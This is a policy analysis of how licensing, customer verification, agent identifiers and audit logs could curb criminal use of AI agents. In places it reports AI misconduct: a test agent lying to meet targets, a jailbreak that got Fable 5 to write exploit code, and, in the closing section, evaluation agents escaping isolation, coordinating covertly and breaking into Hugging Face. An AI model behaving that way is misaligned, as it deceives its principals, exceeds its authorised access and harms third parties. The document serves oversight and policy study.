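| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly providers of systems for listed uses | Conformity assessment before sale, once the delayed duties apply | Usually no |
| China, filing rules | Many public generative AI services | Security assessment and filing | In practice, yes |
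| White House accord | Companies that signed it | Voluntary safeguards | No |

Two other California bills were introduced in 2025. Under the original version of SB 813, developers could volunteer to be certified by private bodies, and those certified would gain some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would create a register of AI auditors. Neither proposal would require deployers to get permission.

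Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, fine them and restrict or withdraw their models, but developers do not need its approval before releasing a model. The rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has delayed, come closer to licensing because a provider must complete an assessment before selling the system. In most of the listed fields, though, providers can carry out the assessment themselves. Malgieri and Pasquale distinguish these rules from their own proposal, which would require permission from a public authority.

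China's filing rules come closest to a licence. Since 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file details with the authorities if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials have tested models and made companies wait for approval before launch, so the filing works much like American pesticide registration. However, the rules focus heavily on politically sensitive content, and an approved service may still be useful for fraud.

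The US federal government has considered a stricter approach than its present voluntary one. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said in 2026 that the administration might release advanced models only after they had been "proven safe", as with a drug. The White House chief of staff then appeared to back away from the idea. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that by late July the government was close to finishing a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release, though it was unclear how voluntary the scheme would be. In September six AI and chip companies signed the non-binding White House accord. In October the Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* complained that the country has no licensing for frontier AI and no legal authority to halt it.

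The complaint about licensing is correct, but the claim about halting models is too strong. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that US export controls made two of Anthropic's models unavailable from 12 June until 1 July 2026. It also describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would let the government block dangerous models from being deployed.

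Anthropic has circulated a narrower bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that under the bill, only a federal judge could halt a model, at the request of the Department of Commerce. The model would have to pose a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Extortion is not on that list, and it would take more than 11,000 extortions of Kendall's size to reach $1 billion.

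Most of these rules would not affect the sales-agent company. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that governments have usually set their thresholds by the computing power used to train a model. The EU, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The sales-agent company adds tools and permissions to someone else's model without doing any training itself, and those additions may be what makes the model useful to a criminal.

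### What a licence would catch and what it would miss

No country appears to have licensed ordinary deployers of agents as a way to prevent crime, so there is no direct evidence of how well it would work. Ansari's survey gives some idea of which licence conditions would be practical. He examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI models in use, and found that major companies already sell or operate the technology behind 15 of them. But he concludes that these 15 are ready to use only if the deployer cooperates and the user is no more than moderately skilled.

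A licence could make more deployers cooperate. Suppose the sales-agent company deletes its logs after a week to save on storage. Under liability alone, nobody may notice until a victim complains a month later and the police find nothing to examine. An inspector could discover the practice before then, and could also find companies that ignore complaints or give every new customer's agent unlimited access to payments.

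Licensing could also reduce crimes that nobody ordered. An authority could require a person to answer an agent's requests for permission, so that the agent could not mistake an automated reply for approval, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did in AISI's test. Its inspectors could also give the sales agent an ordinary target for new customers and check whether it lies to reach the target. The agent might behave better during the inspection than afterwards, but the deployer would still have a reason to look for the problem.

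A deployer that never applies for a licence is harder to deal with because it may operate abroad or run an open-weight model secretly. Making unlicensed deployment an offence helps only if investigators can find the deployer. A licensed company may also commit crimes itself, as the executive with the emails would if his company held a licence to run agents.

A dishonest customer is a different problem, because the deployer may have done everything the authority asked. Suppose Kendall's extortionists tell the sales-agent company that they collect overdue debts. They ask the agent to find people's contact details, send firm demands for payment and track who has paid, all of which real debt collectors do. They make the compromising images elsewhere and attach them to the emails themselves. The company keeps complete logs, answers complaints promptly and limits what the agent can spend. An inspector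 could examine its procedures and renew its licence while the extortion continued. The logs might help the police later if the customer gave the company a real name.

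## Does verifying customers keep capable models from criminals?

A know-your-customer (KYC) check is meant to establish a customer's real name before they get access to an agent. Banks have run such checks for decades to catch money launderers, and Microsoft, among others, has called for something similar in AI. Supporters hope that most criminals will avoid a company that checks identities, and that the police will be able to find those who don't.

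### How a check works

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts the banks' procedure to companies that rent out computing power. Most of the steps would also suit a company that supplies agents. Suppose the sales-agent company applies all of them to the extortionists, who claim to be a debt-collection firm.

The company first checks the customer's identity. It asks a firm for its proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and a list of its directors, and checks these against government registries. If the customer is an individual, the company asks for a passport or similar document and may compare the photograph with a live image of the customer's face.

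Next it looks for the beneficial owner, the person who controls the firm. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition: anyone who exercises substantial control over a firm or owns at least a quarter of it. If the director named in the papers is a stranger whom the extortionists paid for the use of his name, a company that checks only the papers will learn nothing about the extortionists.

The company then asks what the customer wants the agent for, and the extortionists write that they collect overdue debts. Egan and Heim admit that such statements are hard to verify. Cloud companies often promise their customers privacy, and some sell "confidential" computing that makes it technically impossible for the provider to see a customer's data. A company that serves a model can check more easily, because the requests pass through its own systems.

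The company uses these answers to assign the customer to a risk tier. Egan and Heim would count a customer as high-risk if, for example, it appeared on a sanctions list, had strong links to a country of concern or could not explain where its money came from. These criteria are better suited to finding foreign armies than fraudsters. A debt-collection firm with a local address and a small order would probably seem harmless.

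After that, the company monitors whether the customer's use fits the stated purpose. For example, a debt collector has no obvious reason to compile a list of a debtor's classmates. If the use doesn't fit, the company can ask questions, restrict or close the account, or report the customer to the authorities. KYC would achieve little without this follow-up, because a customer with genuine papers may still intend to commit a crime.

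### Model companies and cloud companies

Companies that serve models and companies that rent out computers can both verify their customers, but they would catch different people.

Egan and Heim's scheme would have cloud companies verify only customers who bought about as much computing power as developers had needed to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. A cloud company can calculate this from the chip-hours it bills, without looking at the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim mainly wanted to warn the government of major advances in AI, and to stop Chinese military bodies from renting chips that they could not legally buy. They point out that a provider can shut off rented chips at any time, unlike exported chips, which can't be recalled.

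Egan and Heim's proposal would be almost useless against Kendall's extortionists, who want to run a finished model. That takes far less computing power than training one, and Egan and Heim chose not to cover it. They acknowledge that smaller models can already help with malicious cyber activity, but they think a threshold low enough to cover every model would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful.

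A rule that the US Department of Commerce proposed in January 2024 would reach many more customers. It would require American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of foreign persons who open or hold accounts (Department of Commerce, 2024). According to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2024), they would also have to verify the beneficial owners of foreign customers, and their foreign resellers would have to do the same. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, adds that providers would need a procedure for customers who failed verification, and would have to keep records for two years and certify their programmes annually. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, replied that good security practice would prevent more abuse than customer identification.

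The department does not seem to have finished the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy, still lists it as proposed. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, from a company that sells identity checks, also treats the final version as still to come. Even a final rule would leave a large gap because it would cover only foreign customers. American extortionists would face no check, which would give foreign ones good reason to pose as Americans.

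### Trusted access and restricted release

Model companies have introduced their own checks without waiting for a law, mainly in cybersecurity, where a defender and a thief may make the same request.

In February 2026 OpenAI launched a trusted-access programme, which gives verified customers capabilities that the company refuses to others. Individuals who passed an automated identity check found OpenAI's models less likely to obstruct their security work, and a limited set of organisations got more permissive models. OpenAI added further tiers in April, and users approved for the highest could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

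OpenAI's current scheme, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier that also covers offensive work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Blue members get fewer refusals from several general models for tasks such as reviewing code or analysing malware, but GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for them. Red members get fewer refusals from Astra too and can use OpenAI's specialised cybersecurity models, but they need separate approval and must pass stronger verification.

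OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says that applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they want to do, and that approval is not automatic. OpenAI also considers the risks and whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

This partly solves the problem of the penetration tester whose contract the agent cannot check. OpenAI can confirm that he works for a real security firm. But its published criteria cover the applicant and his kind of work, not whether a network's owner has consented to a particular test, so a verified tester could still use the model against a network without permission. Asking for the owner's confirmation before each test would help, though it would slow honest testers down.

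Resellers also make customers harder to verify. The developer of the model behind the sales agent may know the sales-agent company well but know nothing about the debt collectors who use the agent. Botcrawl, a small security news site, reports that OpenAI may limit its more permissive models on other companies' platforms, where it knows less about who is using them and why. The alternative is to rely on the reseller to check its own customers.

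Anthropic has relied more on restricting release. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, Axios reports, because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a wide release. In June it released one underlying model in two forms. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, while a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive security programme, got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. In September OpenAI similarly gave GPT-6 Astra to Daybreak customers first, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

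Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to 40 organisations it had chosen, so it did not have to spot criminals among millions of strangers, as it would if it were screening the public. Kendall's extortionists could not have obtained the model with a forged passport. They would have had to break into one of the chosen organisations or recruit somebody who worked there. However, honest security teams outside the list also have to do without the model.

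Ordinary consumers may also have to identify themselves. Desai (2026), in *The Access Layer Is Now a National Security Asset*, reports that Anthropic has begun using the company Persona to check consumers' documents and faces, and that OpenAI and Google did not yet require this. Desai runs Prove, which also sells identity checks, so he has a commercial interest in this trend.

### The June 2026 shutdown

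In June 2026, export controls took two Anthropic models offline. The controls were not meant to catch criminals, but this is the best-known case of a company suddenly having to distinguish between its users and being unable to.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties (Bloomberg, in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It took effect immediately, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way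 to verify nationality in real time.

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic traces them to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On this account, the order was a response to a jailbreak, and Anthropic's ignorance of its users' nationalities explains only why the shutdown affected everyone.

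Better identity checks might have let Anthropic keep serving Americans, but doing so would still have been complicated. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that many companies reach the models through internal tools and automated agents. Each of those companies would have had to identify its foreign employees and contractors.

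On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The exemption reportedly covered around 100 organisations, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Desai had predicted on 16 June that Anthropic would instead restore access by asking users to prove that they were US citizens.

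On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It had also promised to report malicious activity to the government, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement, according to LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026).

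A nationality test would have been a poor way to stop ordinary crime. It would not have affected an American extortionist. A foreign extortionist might not have needed Fable 5, if Anthropic is right that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration.

The government's power to impose such a test is also uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented. According to Mayer Brown, the department had previously treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, and Congress is considering a bill to cover it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order. OpenAI's Sam Altman, whose company had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, accepted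 the need for safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

### False accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese AI laboratories had used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. Desai puts the total at about 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 accounts. He adds that in June Anthropic told the Senate Banking Committee about a larger campaign, which it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. That campaign involved more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April and June.

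The larger campaign averaged only about 1,150 exchanges per account, or roughly 16 a day over ten weeks, which a busy office worker might match. A company that examined the accounts one at a time might have found nothing wrong with most of them.

Desai treats these campaigns as failures of identity verification. But he also writes that Anthropic accepted the 24,000 accounts without challenge, so the case shows how easily people can open false accounts when nobody checks, and is only weak evidence about whether a serious check would stop them. Faced with such a check, the laboratories might have paid real people to open accounts for them.

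A serious identity check would probably hinder an operation that needs 24,000 accounts more than it would hinder the extortionists. If an identity good enough to pass costs $200 on the black market, opening 24,000 accounts would cost $4.8 million. The extortionists need only one account, so they would spend $200 to take $90,000 from Kendall. KYC is therefore much better suited to stopping schemes that need thousands of accounts, such as mass distillation or large-scale spam, than to stopping a crime that a small group can run from a single login.

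### What happened when banks tried it

Offenders may adapt to customer checks as they did to bank reporting rules. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so some customers split their deposits into smaller sums. Congress eventually made this practice, known as structuring, a crime. Egan and Heim expect developers to do the same by dividing a large training project into pieces below the reporting threshold. They suggest that cloud companies share information to catch this, although antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks evasion would be even easier in AI, because users can spread tasks across accounts and providers or run an open-weight model on their own hardware.

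Banks also took the rules seriously only when somebody enforced them. Egan and Heim recount that regulators neglected the reporting requirement from 1972 to 1985, and compliance was low. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then led to a sharp increase in reports and more evasion by customers.

Shell companies, which exist on paper but do no real business, are another weakness. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easily a suspicious customer could get one. They posed as people who wanted to keep their ownership secret and emailed firms around the world that set up companies. In *Global Shell Games* (2014) they reported that many of the firms were willing to help without asking for the identity documents that international standards require.

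A large AI company that runs the same automated check on everyone should be more consistent than a small firm deciding how to answer an email. But the sales-agent company is more like the firms in the experiment. It wants the customer's money and gains little by checking the customer's papers closely, unless an inspector might check them later.

Even diligent checks may intercept very little. Ronald Pol argued in a 2020 article that money-laundering controls recover only a tiny fraction of criminal money. The Cato Institute makes a similar complaint about the American rules. It says that in one year they cost $59 billion and generated 28 million reports but led to only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, or about one for every 100,000 reports.

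These figures are incomplete because the IRS is only one of the agencies that can use the reports, and because investigations and recovered money don't measure the crimes that people never attempted for fear of a bank's questions. The comparison with AI is also inexact. A bank that finds laundered money is usually dealing with a crime that has already happened, whereas an AI company that turns away an extortionist may prevent one. But it prevents the crime only if the extortionist can't get an equally useful model elsewhere. Banks face the same problem, since a launderer rejected by one bank may find another.

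### How many honest users would a check reject?

When criminals are rare, even a fairly accurate check mostly rejects innocent people. Imagine a company with 10 million accounts, of which criminals hold 1,000. Its check stops 70 per cent of criminals and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of honest users, perhaps because their documents have expired or their names don't match. The check stops 700 criminals and misses 300. It also rejects 1 per cent of the 9,999,000 honest users, or about 100,000 people. The probability that a rejected user is a criminal is

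700 / (700 + 99,990) ≈ 0.7 per cent.

The company therefore turns away about 143 honest people for each criminal it stops. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much the mistakes cost. If each of the 700 criminals would have committed one extortion of Kendall's size, the check prevents $63 million in losses. If the check costs $2 per account, or $20 million in all, that leaves $43 million, or about $430 for each honest user rejected. Losing access to one chatbot probably costs most people less than that, but a business that had built its product on the model could lose far more.

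This calculation assumes that rejected criminals give up. A criminal who tries three stolen identities, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of success, gets through about two times in three. If all 1,000 criminals did this, the check would stop only 343 of them. If half of those 343 switched to another company's model, the check would prevent about 170 extortions, worth roughly $15 million, which is less than it costs to run.

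The company wrongly rejects far fewer honest users for each criminal it stops if it checks only the people who ask for something dangerous. Suppose that 20,000 users want the model to write working attack code, and that 200 of them are criminals. The same check stops 140 criminals and wrongly rejects 198 honest users, fewer than two for each criminal stopped. The ratio improves because criminals now make up 1 per cent of the people checked instead of 0.01 per cent, even though the check is no more accurate.

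### Privacy, speech and narrower checks

The Cato Institute argues that the case for broad KYC rests on a series of assumptions that do not hold for AI. They include the claims that other remedies are inadequate, that companies can identify risky transactions precisely, that nobody will misuse the information companies collect, and that detection will lead to enforcement.

In one of Cato's examples, two users ask a model to map the exposed services of a network. One is looking for weaknesses for a rural hospital system, and the other belongs to a ransomware gang. Their prompts are identical, so the company can distinguish them only by learning more about them. If it simply asks, the hospital's tester will tell the truth and the gang member will lie. Cato concludes that know-your-customer (KYC) checks would screen users for candour more than for criminality.

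This is a good argument against taking customers at their word. It is also why verification could be useful, since the hospital can confirm that it hired the tester and no hospital will vouch for the gang.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. A company that asked thousands of security firms to describe their work would build a record of who was testing which systems and where the weak points were. Someone who stole it would have a list of targets. US banks must keep records covered by these rules for five years, and Cato expects regulators to push for something similar in AI. Anthropic already keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days, which it says lets it study and counter jailbreaks.

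Cato also fears that customer checks would discourage free inquiry. Security researchers, academics and journalists often ask models how attacks work. If they know that a company is recording these questions for possible government review, some will stop asking, and others will move to foreign or open-weight models that no American company can observe. Driving them away would reduce both legitimate research and the company's ability to notice misuse.

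Cato wants governments to try higher penalties, better-funded enforcement and support for good security practice before imposing KYC. Better security protects victims whatever model the attacker uses. Higher penalties would do much less to stop Kendall's extortionists, because the police don't know who they are. Cato also expects agencies to avoid difficult foreign cases and concentrate on start-ups.

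Cato does accept KYC where a company gives a small set of partners early access to its most capable systems. OpenAI and Anthropic already do something close to this in cybersecurity, so the remaining disagreement is how much further to go. Extending the checks to a few other dangerous capabilities seems reasonable, since relatively few honest people would need those capabilities. Checking everyone who wants an ordinary agent is much harder to justify. But Kendall's extortionists need mostly ordinary abilities, so a narrow check would not stop them from getting an agent.

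Privacy-preserving credentials might make wider checks more tolerable. Desai describes credentials that would let users prove their nationality, age or fraud history without giving the AI company a face scan to store, though he concedes that adoption is uneven. A bank or government office, for example, could check a customer's documents once and issue the credential, and the AI company would see only the result. A thief who broke into the AI company would find much less to steal. But the company would no longer know the customer's name, so if Kendall went to the police, they would have to get it from whoever issued the credential, probably with a court order. The issuer would also need to have kept a record linking the credential to the account.

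## Can an agent's actions be traced to the person behind it?

The company that supplied the extortionists' agent may know their real names, but Kendall doesn't know which company it was. The police would have to link the few traces he has, such as the email address and the wallet, to a particular agent, and then link that agent to its principal. An agent identifier would help if the agent had to show it to the people it dealt with. An audit log could then reveal what the principal had asked for.

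### Why is it hard to say which agent acted?

In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-weight agents to test nearby networks. Three months later the FBI knocks on the door, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. An agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the connections, but nobody admits to running it, and the open-weight agents no longer exist.

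Kendall's extortionists could create the same confusion on purpose. They could use one copy of a model to look up his relatives and another to write to him, delete both that evening, and switch to another company's model the next day. Arbel and colleagues point out that starting a new copy is far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a shell company.

An identifier can attach to several different things, and each gives the police a different kind of help.

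| What the identifier names | Example | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Astra | Which developer trained it |
| Running copy | One session, with its own history and tools | Which instructions and actions belong together |
| Operator | The sales-agent company | Who holds the logs and can stop the agent |
| Principal | The extortionists | Who gave the orders |

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue for identifying each running copy of an AI system, which they call an instance and which corresponds roughly to one user's chat session. They compare its identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which lets an inspector look up the history of one particular Boeing 747. The identifier could also link to information such as safety tests, past incidents and the deployer's name. If an agent started further copies, their identifiers could point back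 to the original, so an investigator who found the copy that wrote to Kendall could find the one that chose him as a victim.

Identifying the copy does not by itself identify a person. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call that further link identity binding. Somebody verifies a legal identity, perhaps through the checks a company makes when a customer opens an account, and then ties it to an agent or its actions. They compare this to a car's number plate, which does not show the driver's name but lets the authorities find it.

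### How would a traceable transaction work?

Suppose a shop owner wants an agent to buy up to $500 of printer supplies by Friday. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes three linked digital credentials, called tokens, for such tasks. The tokens extend OpenID Connect, a widely used standard for signing in to one website with an account from another.

The shop owner signs in with an identity provider, which issues a token that confirms her identity. The agent has a second token that describes it and lets others check the description. She then signs a third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two. It permits the agent to spend up to $500 on printer supplies, expires on Friday, and gives an address where a retailer can check whether she has cancelled it.

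A user signs a payment instruction with a secret key that only she holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature is hers, and the check will fail if a thief changes $500 to $5,000.

The agent finds a retailer and presents the tokens. The retailer checks the signatures, that the permission is still valid, and that the order is within the permission's limits. If so, it accepts the order and sends a receipt. The retailer records the order and the tokens, the agent's operator records the instructions and actions, and the identity provider keeps the account details.

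Suppose the police discover that the agent paid with a stolen card. They start with the retailer's record, which contains the delegation token and the time of the order. The operator uses these to find the session, and the identity provider supplies the owner's name. The session log may show that she told the agent to use the card, which would make her a suspect. It may instead show that the agent read a web page where a thief had hidden instructions to use the card, which would help to clear her.

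According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), agents often impersonate their users, so a website can't tell the two apart. A token that names both the user and the agent would fix this. *AI Identity* (2026) explains why existing sign-in standards do not easily solve this problem. The most common one assumes that a person gives consent on the spot and that one program then contacts one service, but an agent may act hours later and contact many services. A newer standard partly solves this by letting the user approve a request on a phone while the agent works elsewhere.

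Delegation between agents needs further rules. If the shop owner's agent hires a second agent to compare prices, it must not give away more authority than it has. Let *S*₀ be the set of actions she permitted, and let *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on be the actions that each agent permits the next to take. Under the scheme in *SARC* (2026), the last agent may do only what everyone before it allowed:

authority = *S*₀ ∩ *S*₁ ∩ … ∩ *S*ₖ.

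If the person who authorized an agent cancels her permission, everything further down the chain of delegation loses its authority. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) would require a service to check the whole chain, and recommends time limits on each step.

These rules still don't limit combined spending. If the agent lets two helpers spend $400 each, both are within the $500 limit, but together they can spend $800, so somebody must keep a running total. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a system in which an agent would have to reserve part of the remaining budget before getting a single-use credential.

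None of this tests whether the purchase is lawful. Kendall's extortionists could sign a valid authorisation for their agent to send emails. The authorisation would not stop the agent, though it would be excellent evidence against them if the police could find it and the name on it were real.

### Should registered companies own agents?

Arbel and colleagues want a legal body to back the credentials. They distinguish "thin" identity, which links an AI system's action to a human, from "thick" identity, which identifies the agent itself as a lasting entity with its own goals. They think the law needs both because an agent makes many decisions that no human reviews, and punishing a careful user for one of them would not deter the agent.

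Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and take part in lawsuits. When the owner creates it, one agent receives a master key that lets it act for the company and issue narrower permissions to other agents. In the internet example, one copy could inspect the network settings without changing them, and another could spend up to $100. The law would treat every action under the company's credentials as the company's own, so the company couldn't escape liability by blaming an agent that had exceeded its instructions.

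A public registry would hold each A-corp's public keys and record its owners. A bank could check an agent's credential in a fraction of a second, much as a web browser checks that a site is genuine. The registry could also show what each agent is allowed to do, so a bank would reject a $20,000 transfer from an agent with a $10,000 limit.

Arbel and colleagues believe the law should eventually make registration compulsory for agents that take economically significant public actions. Businesses and platforms would have to check an agent's credentials, and a business that failed to do so might share liability for the harm the agent caused. Unregistered agents would lose access to legitimate finance, and people who presented forged credentials could face civil or criminal penalties. Arbel and colleagues also suggest a lighter version that covers only high-risk fields such as finance, health care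 and critical infrastructure.

There are good reasons not to rely on voluntary registration. Some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with, and the mixer that launders Kendall's money sells anonymity. Victims often have no chance to check whether an agent is registered. Kendall never agreed to do business with Zeke Milan, so he couldn't have refused to deal with an unregistered agent.

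The owner's name is the weak point, because the extortionists could pay a stranger to pose as the owner, just as they could to get past a customer check. Arbel and colleagues would also usually limit an owner's liability to what he had put into the A-corp, partly to encourage people to register. Courts could hold him liable for more if he had ordered the wrongdoing or left the company with too little money. An A-corp with $1,000 in it could not repay Kendall's $90,000, so it would help Kendall mainly by leading the police to the owner.

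The case for thick identity is more speculative. Arbel and colleagues reason that agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so an agent running an A-corp would guard its key, avoid fines and share control only with agents whose goals matched its own. They also expect badly run A-corps to go broke. Their evidence includes a simulation in which language models responded to changing legal incentives, but this falls far short of showing that a market would produce stable, law-abiding companies.

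This reasoning also assumes that the company has a reason to stay in business. The extortion takes about a day, and the owners could withdraw the money and abandon the A-corp before anyone sued. The threat of bankruptcy would do little to deter a company set up for a single crime.

### What is in use today?

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, reports that some cloud-based agents already sign the requests they send to websites. A website can use the signature to check which operator sent the request. For anything important, Loosemore recommends that the service also confirm that the user permitted the particular action and apply its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh request for confirmation.

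Payment companies have developed these ideas furthest. *Provable Authority* describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs a mandate tied to the contents of a transaction and gets a receipt. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants verify an agent, and a protocol from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe standardises how agents check out. Loosemore thinks early payment schemes show that signed instructions can work, but does not know whether the same approach will suit benefits, health or housing. A mandate for a request like "sort out my housing complaint" is harder to write than one for a purchase, which can specify a product and a price.

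Work on common standards is less advanced. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes traceable identity as a principle. It recommends that model developers report significant changes to a model, agent developers build the systems that issue credentials, and deployers renew those credentials when an agent or its model changes. These measures would help trace an agent that switches models halfway through a job.

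The EU's AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, but Chan, Kolt and colleagues point out that people may still not know which system it is. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that existing systems usually treat controlling an agent's actions and tracing them to a human as separate concerns. A retailer may therefore block an order above the $500 limit without recording whose agent placed it.

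### What makes a log useful as evidence?

A log is useful evidence only if it covers the important steps. *SARC* would record the whole chain from the original principal to the last agent. For each action, it would also record which agent chose it, which agent carried it out and with what tool, and what authority that agent had at the time. A summary such as "the agent decided to contact Kendall" would not show whether a person had told it to.

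Ordinary office habits can also make it hard to trace an agent's actions to a person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that act through an account shared by several people, and agents that serve several people without recording who requested each task. If ten employees share an account and one of them uses the agent to commit fraud, the log may identify the agent but not the employee. The remedy is to give each agent a separate identity and record who requested each task.

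The people who keep a log may also want to change it. The executive who told his company's agent to delete emails would probably want to delete the record of that instruction too. One safeguard is to give each entry a fingerprint that depends on the one before:

*h*ᵢ = H(entryᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁),

where H is a function that turns any text into a short code and gives a different code if the text changes. If the executive alters Tuesday's entry, every later fingerprint stops matching. He could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside body. That body could detect the change without ever reading the log.

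Fingerprints can't reveal an action that the company never recorded, but outside records can help. If a retailer's files include an order that doesn't appear in the operator's log, the log is missing an entry.

Investigators also need the log to be kept until a victim complains, and the legal power to see it. If the retailer, operator and identity provider are in three different countries, the police may need help from three governments.

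Keeping logs for longer and making them easier to access makes them better evidence, but also a greater threat to privacy, because people tell agents about their illnesses, debts and legal troubles. Ansari observes that monitoring individual requests to a model intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring its training does not. Using the same identifier for someone at different shops could also let companies build a detailed picture of that person's life.

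Much of the benefit of traceability does not require public names. Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity and release it only to authorised parties, or confirm only that a real person is responsible. Arbel and colleagues compare their scheme to a credit card, where the shop sees a valid card and the bank reveals the customer only under legal process. But they also want A-corps to disclose their owners and record changes of ownership publicly. If anyone can search the registry, a shop can look up the owner, which removes much of the promised privacy. Preserving it would mean requiring a court order for access to owners' names, at least when the owner is a private individual.

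Companies could also keep different parts of a log for different lengths of time. An investigator needs the identifiers, times and actions to connect one company's records to another's, and these reveal less than whole conversations. Keeping them for two years and most conversations for a month seems a reasonable compromise, although deleting conversations would sometimes destroy evidence of what the principal intended.

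### Two incidents that nobody ordered

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, reported from its own investigation that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

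So OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended. If the agents' requests had carried OpenAI's signature, Hugging Face could have contacted the right company as soon as it noticed the requests. Identifiers for individual copies would also have helped OpenAI separate the 700 attacking copies from the other 500. Investigators could evidently reconstruct much from the surviving records, but only after someone knew whose agents to investigate.

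These agents, however, escaped the test environment that was supposed to isolate them, and an agent that can do that may also be able to leave off its signature. OpenAI would have needed to add the signature on network equipment the agents couldn't control, and even that would fail if the agents found another route to the internet.

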